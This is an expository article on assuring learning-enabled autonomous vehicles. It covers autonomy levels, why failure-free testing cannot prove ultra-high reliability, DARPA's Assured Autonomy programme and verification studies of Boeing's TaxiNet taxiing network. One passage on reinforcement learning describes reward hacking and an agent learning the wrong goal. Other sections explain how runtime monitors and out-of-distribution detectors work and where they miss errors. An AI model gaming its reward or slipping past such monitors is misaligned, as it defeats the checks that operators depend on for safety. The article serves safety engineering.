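# Learning-enabled autonomy and the assurance gap on military and civil platforms

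## Autonomy levels, learned components and the limits of testing

Learning-enabled autonomy is the use of machine learning in vehicles and other machines that carry out tasks with little or no human control. Developers of uncrewed aircraft, off-road ground vehicles, naval vessels and driverless cars all rely on it to some degree, because nobody can write down in advance every situation such a machine will meet. This argument helped motivate a research programme at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. But learning makes it difficult to decide whether a machine is safe enough to use. *Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave safely and correctly in its intended use. Engineers have decades of practice in assuring conventional software, but much of that practice works poorly for software whose behaviour comes from training. The *assurance gap*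 is the difference between the confidence a use requires and the confidence the available evidence supports.

### What a level of autonomy measures

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) explains that counting human involvement is not enough to measure autonomy, because a washing machine completes a whole cycle without human help but nobody would call it highly autonomous. The framework grew out of workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 2003 with military and civilian agencies. It scores an uncrewed system on three axes. Mission complexity rises with tight time limits, demands for precision, coordination with other units, rules of engagement and the presence of an adversary. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, light, radio interference and anything that moves. Human independence is the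 extent to which the system senses, plans and acts without its operator.

Each axis score is a weighted average of more detailed measurements, such as the percentage of a mission that the onboard processors plan and execute. Huang and colleagues thought that averaging the three scores into a single number would probably over-simplify them. They kept the term "level of autonomy" for the human-independence axis and treated the other two axes as its context. In this sense, a level of autonomy is how much of a task a system does without a human, for a given mission and environment.

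An article from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, applies the model to two aircraft. A medium-altitude long-endurance drone flies slowly, at around Mach 0.3, within reach of many air defences, on missions that are complex in every respect the model names. Its autonomy is relatively low because its human operators keep the decisions. A hypersonic strike vehicle would fly a simpler mission, much like that of today's cruise missiles, and its autonomy is expected to be relatively high. Measured by human independence alone, the strike vehicle is more autonomous, but it needs only a smart autopilot, so a high level of autonomy need not involve any learning.

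Cars have a better-known scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (the system can drive anywhere a human driver could). At Level 2 the human must supervise throughout. At Level 3 the system drives but may prompt the human to take over. At Level 4 it needs no human fallback within a stated operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its developer designed it for. The level specifies who drives but not how large the domain is. A shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace and a taxi that crosses a city at night in the rain can both be Level 4, but evidence about the shuttle is of very little use in assessing the taxi.

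The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy and develop a reference framework for autonomous systems. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) dates the board's report to July 2012. The recommendation has some merit, since Huang and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how to measure the abilities behind human independence, and that the steps between levels may be partly subjective. The three axes are still useful as a checklist, because nobody can test a claim of high autonomy that leaves out the mission or the environment.

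### Which part of the system is learned

The ALFUS workshops left open whether learning should count among the basic capabilities of an autonomous system. In practice, autonomy and learning vary independently. A cruise missile can reach its target without a learned component (a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience), while a car with a person at the wheel may depend on a trained network to find the lane markings. Which part of a platform was trained determines what a mistake looks like and whether anything downstream could catch it.

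The learned part is often perception. A neural network takes in camera, radar or lidar data and labels what it detects, such as a patch of road or a person. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes a modular design in which a perception subsystem builds a model of the world from such labels, a planning subsystem computes a path the vehicle can physically follow, and a controller keeps the vehicle on that path. Everything after perception can be conventional software. A perception mistake is a false description of the scene, such as a bush labelled as a rock, and engineers can check for it if they have the correct labels.

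Learned control replaces some or all of the later steps with a network that outputs a steering angle, a torque or a control-surface deflection. In the extreme case, which Ellis and colleagues call end-to-end, one network covers everything from sensor to actuator. They concentrated on modular designs, which were more common in industry and government when they wrote, partly because a human can see what each component is responsible for. An end-to-end network may produce no intermediate map to inspect, so an engineer who sees the vehicle swerve cannot readily tell whether perception or planning failed.

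Learned tactics concern larger choices, such as which way to turn in a dogfight or how several vehicles should divide up a search. These choices often have no correct answer to use as a label, so developers use reinforcement learning (as they sometimes do for control), in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The problem consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a, s′). Training searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected future reward. Designers express what they want mainly through R, which is hard to write. Ellis and colleagues describe reward hacking, where a robot maximises its reward in a way nobody intended and often fails at its task. In a subtler example they give, a programmer believes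 that an agent has learned to travel to a goal square, when it has actually learned to travel to a green square. If the goal was green throughout training, no test in the training environment could distinguish the two.

Developers can freeze a learned component before use, fixing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or let it keep learning in the field. A frozen network may still behave unpredictably on inputs unlike any in its training data, but its test results describe the version that enters service. A component that keeps learning soon differs from the version that passed the tests. Frozen components also change whenever the developer retrains them and issues an update.

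### How engineers assure conventional software

Conventional assurance breaks a large claim into smaller ones. Suppose an aircraft needs a warning when it is low and its wheels are still up. Engineers write a requirement precise enough to test: if the height is below 500 feet and the landing gear is not locked down, sound the warning within half a second. They break this into lower-level requirements for the height calculation, the gear sensor and the timing, and programmers write code for each. Traceability means that every requirement is linked to the code that implements it, and every piece of code is linked back to a requirement that justifies it.

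Each requirement then gets its own tests, including edge cases such as 499, 500 and 501 feet, gear locked and gear halfway. Structural coverage checks the tests themselves. A tool records which statements and branches ran during testing, and code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. For airborne software whose failure could be catastrophic, the standard DO-178C calls for a stricter form of coverage, in which tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The gear warning needs three tests for this: low with gear up (warning), low with gear down (no warning) and high with gear up (no warning).

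None of this yields a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on certain methods of predicting software reliability, because the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed". Confidence comes from the whole argument that people stated what the program should do, showed which code does it, and exercised all of that code. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes confidence in the development process from confidence in tests of the finished product. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, generally draws on both.

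### What changes with a neural network

Developers use learning because nobody can specify a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. They collect examples, which stand in for the specification. Dstl explains that the training data express part of the requirements, but imprecisely. If the data do not show the intended behaviour, the trained algorithm will not show it either, and it may also pick up unwanted regularities in the data. It is much harder for a reviewer to notice that people in wheelchairs are missing from a million photographs than from a written requirement.

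Learned components also lack traceability. A large network has millions of parameters, and training sets them together. An engineer cannot point to the ones that implement "stop for pedestrians", or name the requirement that justifies any particular one. Designers have some indirect influence, for example through the loss function, which sets the penalty for each error during training. Dstl gives the example of a network mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign, an error that should carry a far heavier penalty than most. But a heavier penalty only makes an error rarer in training and does not rule it out in use.

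Structural coverage means almost nothing for a neural network. A typical network runs on a short program that multiplies inputs by parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and repeats this for the next layer. One photograph of an empty road runs practically every line, and both sides of the negative-or-not branch, because some of the sums will be negative and others positive. A coverage tool would therefore report near-complete coverage after a single test. But the network's behaviour depends on its parameters and its inputs, and there are far too many inputs to try. There are about 10 to the power of 2.4 million possible one-megapixel greyscale images with 256 shades per pixel.

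Dstl recommends considering coverage of the inputs, and distinguishes mathematically even spacing from coverage that is meaningful in context, such as similar numbers of images from each kind of weather. This is sensible advice, but someone has to choose the contexts, and there will be no images for any context they overlook. Individual tests are also harder to run than for conventional code because the correct output is hard to describe, so engineers cannot simply generate millions of tests and mark them automatically.

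Networks are also harder to repair than conventional programs. When a conventional program fails a test, engineers find the faulty lines, change them, and use the traces to work out what else the change could affect. When a network fails, they have no equivalent lines to correct, so they usually add examples of the failure and retrain it. This changes parameters that every other input also depends on. The retrained network may handle the new case but do worse on others it used to get right, and nobody can predict which. Dstl's guidance is to retest after every change to the data, algorithm or hardware.

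With the structural argument this thin, most of the weight falls on tests of the finished system.

### How much failure-free testing proves

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, and that what happens in one hour is independent of what happens in another. The probability of n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

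e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n, or about 3/n.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) tabulate the same result in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence. Under civil aviation guidance, a failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Setting 3/n equal to 10⁻⁹ gives 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

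| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One vehicle, running nonstop | 100 vehicles, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Under the same bound, an ordinary test campaign supports only a weak claim. After 1,000 failure-free flight hours, a developer can claim only a failure rate below 3 in 1,000 per hour, which is three million times the airliner figure. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and if engineers then repair the software, the count of failure-free hours should restart from zero.

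In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center asked how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Per hour, that requirement is ten times stricter than the airliner figure. The mean time to failure is 10/(−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)), or about 10 billion hours. One unit on test would need 1.1 million years, and 10,000 units in parallel would still need 114 years. Ladkin and Littlewood treat this paper and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) as the two canonical works on the subject, and conclude from them that statistical evaluation alone is rarely sufficient for critical software.

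In a Bayesian calculation, someone who begins with no opinion about the failure rate λ (a flat prior over all positive rates) and then sees t hours without failure should put the chance of surviving a further s hours at t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving a thousand more is therefore one half. An engineer who begins with good reasons to expect a low rate can claim a higher chance. For conventional software, those reasons come from the requirements, the traces and the coverage, evidence that a neural network lacks.

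### Where the assumptions fail

This bound is optimistic because it holds only under conditions that real programmes seldom meet. One condition is that trials are independent. A drone that films the same valley on forty mornings accumulates many hours in only one place, and the number of effectively independent trials is closer to the number of distinct places, seasons and opponents than to the number of hours flown. The failure rate may also vary over a mission, in which case, as Butler and Finelli note, testers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission and need even more data. Restarting a system does not always clear its previous state either. Ladkin and Littlewood mention that the Linux kernel leaves part of its working memory uninitialised at start-up, as a seed for random numbers, so data from one run can carry over into the next.

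The software also has to stay the same, but developers of learned components retrain them often. Carrying credit forward from one version to the next assumes that each version improves on the last. Butler and Finelli examined this idea for conventional programs, using reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures found so far. In one program the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. To reach the one-in-a-billion region on that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the wait for the last one alone would be about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that repairs keep helping at the same pace, which developers cannot count on when they retrain a component.

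The next assumption is that test conditions represent the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical in the two, and that "very similar" is not enough. They imagine software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never appears in the operating history. A new customer's inputs match the history except that they occasionally include the combination, so the software keeps failing for that customer despite its excellent record. In a real assessment, a developer assured the assessors that its product did not depend on GPS at all. The assessors turned on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

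In learned components this problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a component was trained on and those it meets in use. Ellis and colleagues warn that accuracy on a test set can create too much confidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected. In a hypothetical example, a vehicle's perception fails once in a million hours in clear air and once in a hundred hours in dust, and dust makes up 0.01% of the test hours. The average failure rate in testing is then about 2 in a million hours. A campaign of 10,000 hours includes one hour of dust and will very probably finish without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 failures in 10,000 hours. If the vehicle is then used where there is dust 20% of the time, the failure rate rises to about 2 in 1,000 hours with no change to the software.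 That is a thousand times the rate in testing and nearly seven times the upper bound. In war the shift may be deliberate, since an opponent has good reason to look for inputs that the developer never collected.

Finally, testers must notice every failure. If a network misses a person standing well clear of the road, no accident follows and the log may not show the error. To count such failures, engineers need to know the correct output at every moment of the test, which is the labelling problem again on a much larger scale.

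### Ways of easing the burden

Computers have made it far more feasible to accumulate the required test hours in simulation than it was in 1993. Ten thousand simulators running at ten times real speed would complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. However, those hours would bound the failure rate only in the simulator. Dstl points out that a synthetic test environment has to represent the operational one suitably and that this can be hard to demonstrate, so simulation doesn't remove the problem of showing that test conditions are representative.

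Redundancy can make conventional software more reliable, but how much depends on whether the programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, independently, and the system goes by majority vote, it fails on about 3 inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that testing can never establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the evidence at higher rates is against it. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Networks that share training data seem, if anything, more likely than separately written programs to fail on the same inputs.

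Runtime assurance uses a simpler, trusted monitor to override the learned component near a safety limit. This shifts part of the assurance burden back onto conventional software, but not all of it, because, as Dstl observes, a system that spends most of its time in a safe stop is not much use.

The remaining option is to set a reliability target low enough to test. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can bound the unsafe failure rate, but in practice not tightly enough for avionics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. The target depends largely on exposure, meaning how many systems are in use, for how long, and who is near them. An uncrewed ground vehicle on a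 closed range might need to show no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. That takes 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which twenty vehicles working eight hours a day would log in a little over six months. The result would apply only to that range, the weather in those months, and that version of the software.

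## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme and its argument for learning

Assured Autonomy was a DARPA research programme on how to show that vehicles with learned components are safe, both before they enter service and while they operate. DARPA announced it in August 2017, according to Vardhan's *DARPA Assured Autonomy*, the web page of a contributor from Vanderbilt University. Universities and companies built assurance tools, and Boeing, Northrop Grumman and a US Army vehicle research centre led the trials on real vehicles. In its description of the programme, DARPA also argues for putting learned software into military vehicles.

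### The argument for learning

DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, the programme description, gives three reasons why autonomous systems have been slow to reach safety-critical military use. Together they form an argument:

1. Without a high level of autonomy that people can rely on, a system needs a lot of attention from its operators. This limits what a force gains from it and creates new problems in sharing control between people and machines.
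2. Higher autonomy in uncertain, unstructured and changing environments increasingly involves machine learning.
3. The machine-learning techniques in wide use are unpredictable and lack a mathematical framework for guaranteeing correctness, while military users need predictable behaviour and strong assurance.

The US defence department must then either do without the autonomy or find new ways to assure learned components, and DARPA set out to find them.

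The first step is fairly easy to accept, but the words "that people can rely on" matter because operators have to watch a vehicle they don't trust. A learned component without assurance may therefore save no labour.

The second step reports a trend, which does not prove that learning is necessary, because the trend would look the same if engineered software could do the job and learning were merely quicker or cheaper. One counterexample is the automatic ground collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter, which has no learned component yet takes control from the pilot in an emergency. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares this with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment when recovery is still possible, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. Engineers could write explicit rules for this because the terrain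 does not move, the aircraft's performance is well understood, and one manoeuvre is enough for nearly every case.

This example shows that high autonomy does not always need learning. But DARPA's claim is about unstructured environments, and mapped terrain is fairly structured. In the ALFUS framework's terms, the system has high human independence during the recovery but faces low environmental complexity.

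Hybrid designs, which combine learned perception with handwritten decision rules, are a stronger objection to DARPA's argument because they avoid reward hacking and the other problems of learned control. If these designs work well enough, the argument supports learned perception and little else.

The best reply is that some environments are impossible to specify in advance. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a runway, which is hard to define in pixels. A handwritten rule such as "find the white line" fails when the line is worn, wet or under a tyre mark, and each exception needs another rule. Ellis and colleagues extend the point to decisions. There are so many possible states that a vehicle will probably meet some it has never experienced, and it will still have to act.

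This reply works better for perception than for decisions. Engineers would struggle to specify what a runway looks like, but they can easily state that an aircraft should steer towards the middle of it. In air combat, the right decision is difficult to state too. Even for perception, learning does not remove the problem. Nobody can list all the conditions the system might meet, which is a reason to use learning, but without that list nobody can check whether the training data covers them.

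A different sensor can sometimes remove the need for learning. An aircraft could taxi without a camera or neural network by comparing its satellite position with a surveyed map of the airfield. However, it could not navigate this way if the satellite signal were jammed, and it would not detect a truck on the runway. Whether a vehicle needs learning therefore depends on what other sources of information it can rely on during its mission.

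The third step in DARPA's argument is somewhat overstated. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same input, and researchers can prove properties of small networks, as Katz and colleagues did. For networks that process camera images, the main thing missing is a precise statement of which images the proof should cover.

### Continual assurance and its tools

DARPA objected that existing standards mainly suit systems with a human in the loop, and that current practice assumes a system stops learning once in service. Collins Aerospace, which led one of the research teams, adds that engineers seeking civil certification are expected to specify and verify correct behaviour completely before operation, and that military buyers refer to the civil process.

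DARPA's alternative is *continual assurance*. Engineers provide provisional evidence at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it in operation as the system and its surroundings change. Suppose developers have shown that an uncrewed aircraft taxiing by camera keeps to the centreline in dry daylight. The claim holds only under those conditions, so monitors check that they still apply during operation. When it snows, the aircraft stops or signals for help. The developers then collect images of snow, retrain or retest the system, and extend the claim to snow if the results allow it.

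The approach is sensible because it treats the first round of evidence as incomplete. But it works only if the monitors detect the snow and each update leaves the older evidence valid.

**Contracts** describe what each component may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs. For example, a network's contract might guarantee that in daylight its position estimate is within 1 m of the truth and its heading estimate within 5 degrees. The controller's contract might guarantee that, given estimates this accurate, the aircraft stays on the taxiway. Software can then check that the contracts together imply the safety requirement, without analysing the network's internals. Engineers can also use the controller and the aircraft's motion to derive the conditions the network would have to meet, as in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous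 Systems* (2023).

Someone must still show that the network meets its contract. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, measured average errors of about 1.2 m and 7.9 degrees in a taxiing network, so that network would often violate the contract in the example. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, point out that contracts cannot quantify safety when a component fails to meet them.

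Runtime monitors watch the system as it operates. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes some that look for outputs that are outside set bounds or inconsistent with one another, and others that watch the vehicle's own state, such as its position on the runway. It also raises the question of whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the learned component. For taxiing, this is partly possible. A satellite position and a map are enough to detect an aircraft that is about to leave the runway, even if they are too coarse to steer by. But a monitor that looks for unlit trucks must solve a perception problem about as hard as the one it is supposed to check.

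Out-of-distribution detectors are monitors that check whether a new input resembles the training data. Typically, engineers reduce each training image to a short list of numbers and choose a measure of distance from the whole set. The monitor raises an alarm when a new image's distance exceeds a threshold. Vardhan worked on a version that uses random cut forests, which split the data at random into smaller and smaller groups. An unusual input tends to separate from the rest after only a few splits.

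The threshold is a compromise between missing unfamiliar images and raising false alarms. At 30 images a second, a monitor with one false alarm in a thousand images would interrupt the vehicle about every 33 seconds. Engineers can reduce these interruptions by requiring several alarms in a row, but the vehicle then reacts later. At any threshold, this kind of monitor detects unfamiliar images rather than the network's errors, so it may flag an unfamiliar image that the network handles correctly and miss an ordinary one that the network gets wrong.

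*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), which includes taxiing among its examples, uses calibration on known images to turn the network's single estimate into a set of possible positions. The set should include the true position with a chosen frequency. A shield then restricts the actions available to the vehicle. This handles ordinary images on which the network tends to err, but the chosen frequency is guaranteed only if the calibration images resemble those in use.

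**Assurance cases that software can check** link the written safety argument to a formal model of the system. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer used the tool Resolute for this in a taxiing demonstration, alongside the contract checker AGREE. For example, the argument may include the claim that a monitor checks every position estimate before it reaches the controller. Software can look for that connection in the model, and the claim will fail automatically if a redesign removes it. This is an improvement over a document that nobody rereads after each change, but the software cannot determine whether the test images were representative.

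In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) wanted to add probabilities to the assurance case so that it could help a regulator before approval and trigger a switch to a backup during operation. For taxiing, *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) defines the property of interest as a true offset of less than 2 m from the centreline.

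### TaxiNet and its failures

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that estimates where a taxiing aircraft is from the images of a camera on its right wing. It reports the cross-track error p, the distance in metres from the centreline, and the heading error θ, the angle in degrees between the aircraft and the line. A conventional controller turns these into a steering angle. In the version that Katz and colleagues studied, the rule is

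φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 5 m to one side and pointing straight ahead should therefore steer 3.7 degrees back towards the line. The system is a *closed loop* because each estimate moves the aircraft and changes the next image. A small error can correct itself a moment later, or it can carry the aircraft to a place where the network does worse. Accuracy on still images does not show which will happen.

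In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a tool called VerifAI to search for failures in TaxiNet. Assured Autonomy partly funded the work. Boeing at first withheld the details of the training images, so the team at Berkeley did not know where the gaps in them might be. For each run, VerifAI set the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and a flight simulator ran for 30 seconds with TaxiNet in control. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Since runs could start up to 8 m away, the researchers allowed the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 m, after which it had to stay there.

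In over 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. These figures depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose, so they are not failure rates for any real airport. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off around 1,450 m down the runway, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. Results were poor on clear afternoons too, even though the images were bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic results went away.

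The researchers then reran the failures with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network had caused all the failures, not the handwritten controller. This is a mixed result for the argument about hybrid designs, because the controller worked well with correct inputs but could not compensate for the network's bad estimates.

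Retraining on a wider range of images raised the success rate to 82%, and a more evenly spread sample of conditions cut runway departures to 0.6%. A third network, whose training set had extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway, reached 86%. It did better at the crossing but worse than the other retrained networks over the rest of the runway. When the team trained the 82% network further with added images of the crossing, its success rate fell to 73%. Updates under continual assurance could also reduce performance in this way. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody meant to deploy.

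### A proof over generated images

Simulated runs can find failures but cannot rule them out. Katz and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every starting position in a region. NASA and the US National Science Foundation funded their work, which used a much smaller network than Boeing's, with greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels as input.

Verification tools can bound a network's output over a whole range of inputs. To follow a vehicle over time, researchers usually cut the input range into cells and analyse each cell separately. This is impractical with 128 pixels, because cutting each pixel's range in two would give 2 to the power of 128 cells, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and nearly all of them would contain meaningless static.

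Katz and colleagues trained a second network, called a generator, to draw runway images. They used 10,000 flight-simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the true p and θ for each. The generator was part of a generative adversarial network, which also includes a discriminator trained to distinguish the generated images from the originals. The generator takes p, θ and two free variables for differences between images from the same position, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They simplified the generator so that verification tools could handle it, then joined it to the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.

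They divided p and θ into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool found the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could produce. The aircraft's motion over a time step Δt then determines where it can go next:

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ  
θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the taxiing speed, 5 m/s, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 m. Using the extreme values of p, θ and φ in each cell gives a box that contains every possible next state, along with some impossible ones. A verdict of "safe" is therefore a proof, while any other verdict is inconclusive.

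The result was a proof that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 m of the centreline, if it starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. The inconclusive cells on the runway were near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. If the aircraft starts within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centreline, it reaches a region near the middle within 16 seconds and stays there.

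These results hold only for images that the generator can produce. The researchers trained it on simulated images of one stretch of runway and left other weather and times of day for future work. It produced images with odd artefacts when its free variables were near the ends of their range, so the researchers cut that range from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the combinations from the proof. By their measure, this did not significantly reduce how well the generator covered the training images, but it means that they partly chose which images the guarantee would include.

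The researchers checked the coverage by finding, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce. The two were usually similar, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and small differences can matter. *SAVER* (2024) reports a test that added random noise to the pixels. An aircraft that started 5 m from the centreline and 10 degrees off course could not get within 1 m of the line in 100 m of runway with 90% likelihood. The two results are compatible because the noisy images were outside the set covered by the proof and the 1 m limit was far stricter than the proof's.

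For aircraft landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the geometry of the camera, instead of the learned generator, to calculate how the aircraft's position determines the image. This makes the assumption about images explicit, but Katz and colleagues argue that complicated real scenes often have no such exact relation to write down.

### From a table of errors to a probability

Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed a full-sized TaxiNet with 24 layers and colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, which was too large for the method of Katz and colleagues. In their analysis, they replaced the camera and the network with a table showing how often the network produced each estimate for each true position and heading. They filled in the table using 11,108 labelled images from Boeing, with cross-track error sorted into five classes and heading into three.

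| True heading | Images | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined this with simple models of the controller and the aircraft to form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one and a set of probabilities. The program PRISM then calculated the chance of an error within a given number of steps. An error meant being more than 8 m from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees from it. The 8 m limit is much looser than the 1.5 m in the Berkeley tests.

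The published probabilities are enough to work through the first two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. There is a 27% chance that a wrong estimate makes the controller turn right, mostly because the network so often reports "left" when the heading is straight. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right, with a 3.7% chance of another mistaken right turn, which the model counts as exceeding the heading limit. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 1%. The mirror-image route to the left contributes almost nothing, because the network hardly ever mistakes a left heading for a right one. Neither result can be calculated from the network's 70% accuracy on heading alone.

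Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to extract rules linking patterns of activity inside the network to large errors. When an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another. It aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images. Accuracy on the rest rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. The two-step calculation then gives about 0.4%, less than half the earlier figure.

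They found that the guard would very rarely make the system abort, but this result is doubtful. The model treats each new image as an independent draw with a 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. But real images taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same scene. A shadow that triggers the guard in one image will probably trigger it again in the next, and the aircraft will stop far more often than the model predicts.

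The researchers state that their whole analysis assumes that there is no distribution shift and that the test images are independent samples of the images in use. They calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but the program could not get beyond four steps within two hours. The intervals also do not correct for test images that differ in kind from those in use.

Watson and colleagues report that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91.25% of a set of bright images and 53.87% of a set of dark ones. An equal mix would average about 73%, which describes neither condition, so they built a separate table for each and calculated bounds on the chance of error when the conditions follow one another in any order. This is a clear improvement for anticipated changes in lighting, but an expert still has to name the conditions and supply representative images for each.

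### Results on three vehicles and later work

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results of the programme's 18-month first phase. Researchers from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the company SGT tested their aviation tools with Boeing, in simulation and on a small aircraft. During the live taxiing trial, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. It also detected when the testers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. In a demonstration by Collins Aerospace, a monitor intervened when the learned component had a simulated defect. These trials show that the monitors can handle problems the testers prepared. DARPA did not report the number of trials, missed detections or false alarms, so nobody can estimate a failure rate from its account.

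On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. HRL's tools searched for situations in which the learned component would behave unsafely, and simulation confirmed the unsafe behaviour. The vehicle then followed a planned path around obstacles, using a learned component that classifies lidar points as ground or not ground. DARPA reported that this component satisfied mathematical correctness properties and performed significantly better than a baseline, but did not state the properties or the size of the improvement.

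Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected structures on the seafloor without a map. DARPA said that learned components greatly reduced the time and energy the mission needed and let the vehicle do in one mission what would normally take several. This supports the second step of DARPA's argument, since it suggests that learning is useful in an unmapped place, but it is much weaker evidence of safety.

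Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said that important work remained before anyone could deploy these technologies. He wanted the second phase to cover more hazards, scale up the tools and make them more robust to changes in the environment. In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) published a project page, *Assured Autonomy*, which repeats the programme's aims and reports no results. The page is evidence that the office responsible for testing weapons was interested in the programme, but not that any fielded vehicle used the technologies.

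DARPA wanted the programme to produce publicly available tools, and several teams built them. SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* describes one called TrinityAI, from a project with $2.02 million in funding. Ellis and colleagues credit the programme with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring, but argue that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until people work out how such methods fit into ordinary systems engineering. Some of the work was also tested in flight. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a test by Cofer and colleagues of a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance. In 2022 DARPA announced a related programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, which takes the hybrid idea further by aiming to combine learned components with explicit logic.

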